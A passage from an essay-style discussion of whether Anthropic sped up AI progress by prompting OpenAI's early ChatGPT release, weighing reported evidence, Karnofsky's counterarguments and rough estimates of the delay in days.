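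The commenter based this mostly on his belief that OpenAI had released both ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier than it would have without Anthropic. He also thought the effect would compound, because early products attract investment and talent and pressure everyone else to release something new. He described his numbers as vague guesses.

There is good evidence that OpenAI released ChatGPT early. Roose (2023) reported in *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4 in early 2023, along with some chatbots. In mid-November 2022, its executives gave surprised staff two weeks to release a chatbot built on an older model, partly because they worried that rivals might release one first. ChatGPT came out on 30 November. If "early 2023" meant January to March, OpenAI released a chatbot one to four months ahead of plan. But OpenAI released GPT-4, which it had finished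 training in August 2022, on 14 March 2023, and that date still fits the original plan.

It is less clear that Anthropic was the reason. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* reports that Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in early 2022 but kept it from the public to do safety research. OpenAI had similar projects under way, and some of its employees were working on a "super-assistant", so it would probably have released a chatbot before long without Anthropic. Its executives could also have been just as worried about Google.

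Karnofsky challenged the last part of the argument, replying that releasing a product some months early is very different from making transformative AI arrive that much sooner. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, its researchers would have kept working, and GPT-4 would have been just as impressive when it came out. Policymakers would also have started paying attention later, which might have delayed regulation that could slow AI down. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so he isn't neutral, but his argument doesn't depend on trusting him.

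We can combine these links using more invented numbers. Suppose ChatGPT came out 75 days early, Anthropic caused a third of that, and each day of earlier release brought transformative AI forward by half a day. Anthropic's effect would be 75 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 12.5 days. To get three to five months from ChatGPT alone, Anthropic would have to have caused all 75 days, and each of those days would have to bring transformative AI forward by 1.2 to 2 days. The commenter did expect compounding of this kind, but the estimate assumes that neither Google nor OpenAI's own plans contributed to the early release.

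OpenAI's internal messages from autumn 2022 could settle much of this, if they showed which rivals its executives feared and when they had expected to launch GPT-4. They couldn't show how much a few months of ChatGPT affected later research. To estimate that, one would want to know how much investors and other laboratories had planned to spend before ChatGPT came out, and how much of the later increase was a reaction to it.

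Karnofsky also thought that one company adds little pressure when there are many competitors. The commenter replied that hardly anyone else was close to OpenAI, which was a fair point in 2023. By late 2026 several companies had models near the frontier, so the next cheap model will probably add less pressure than Anthropic did then.
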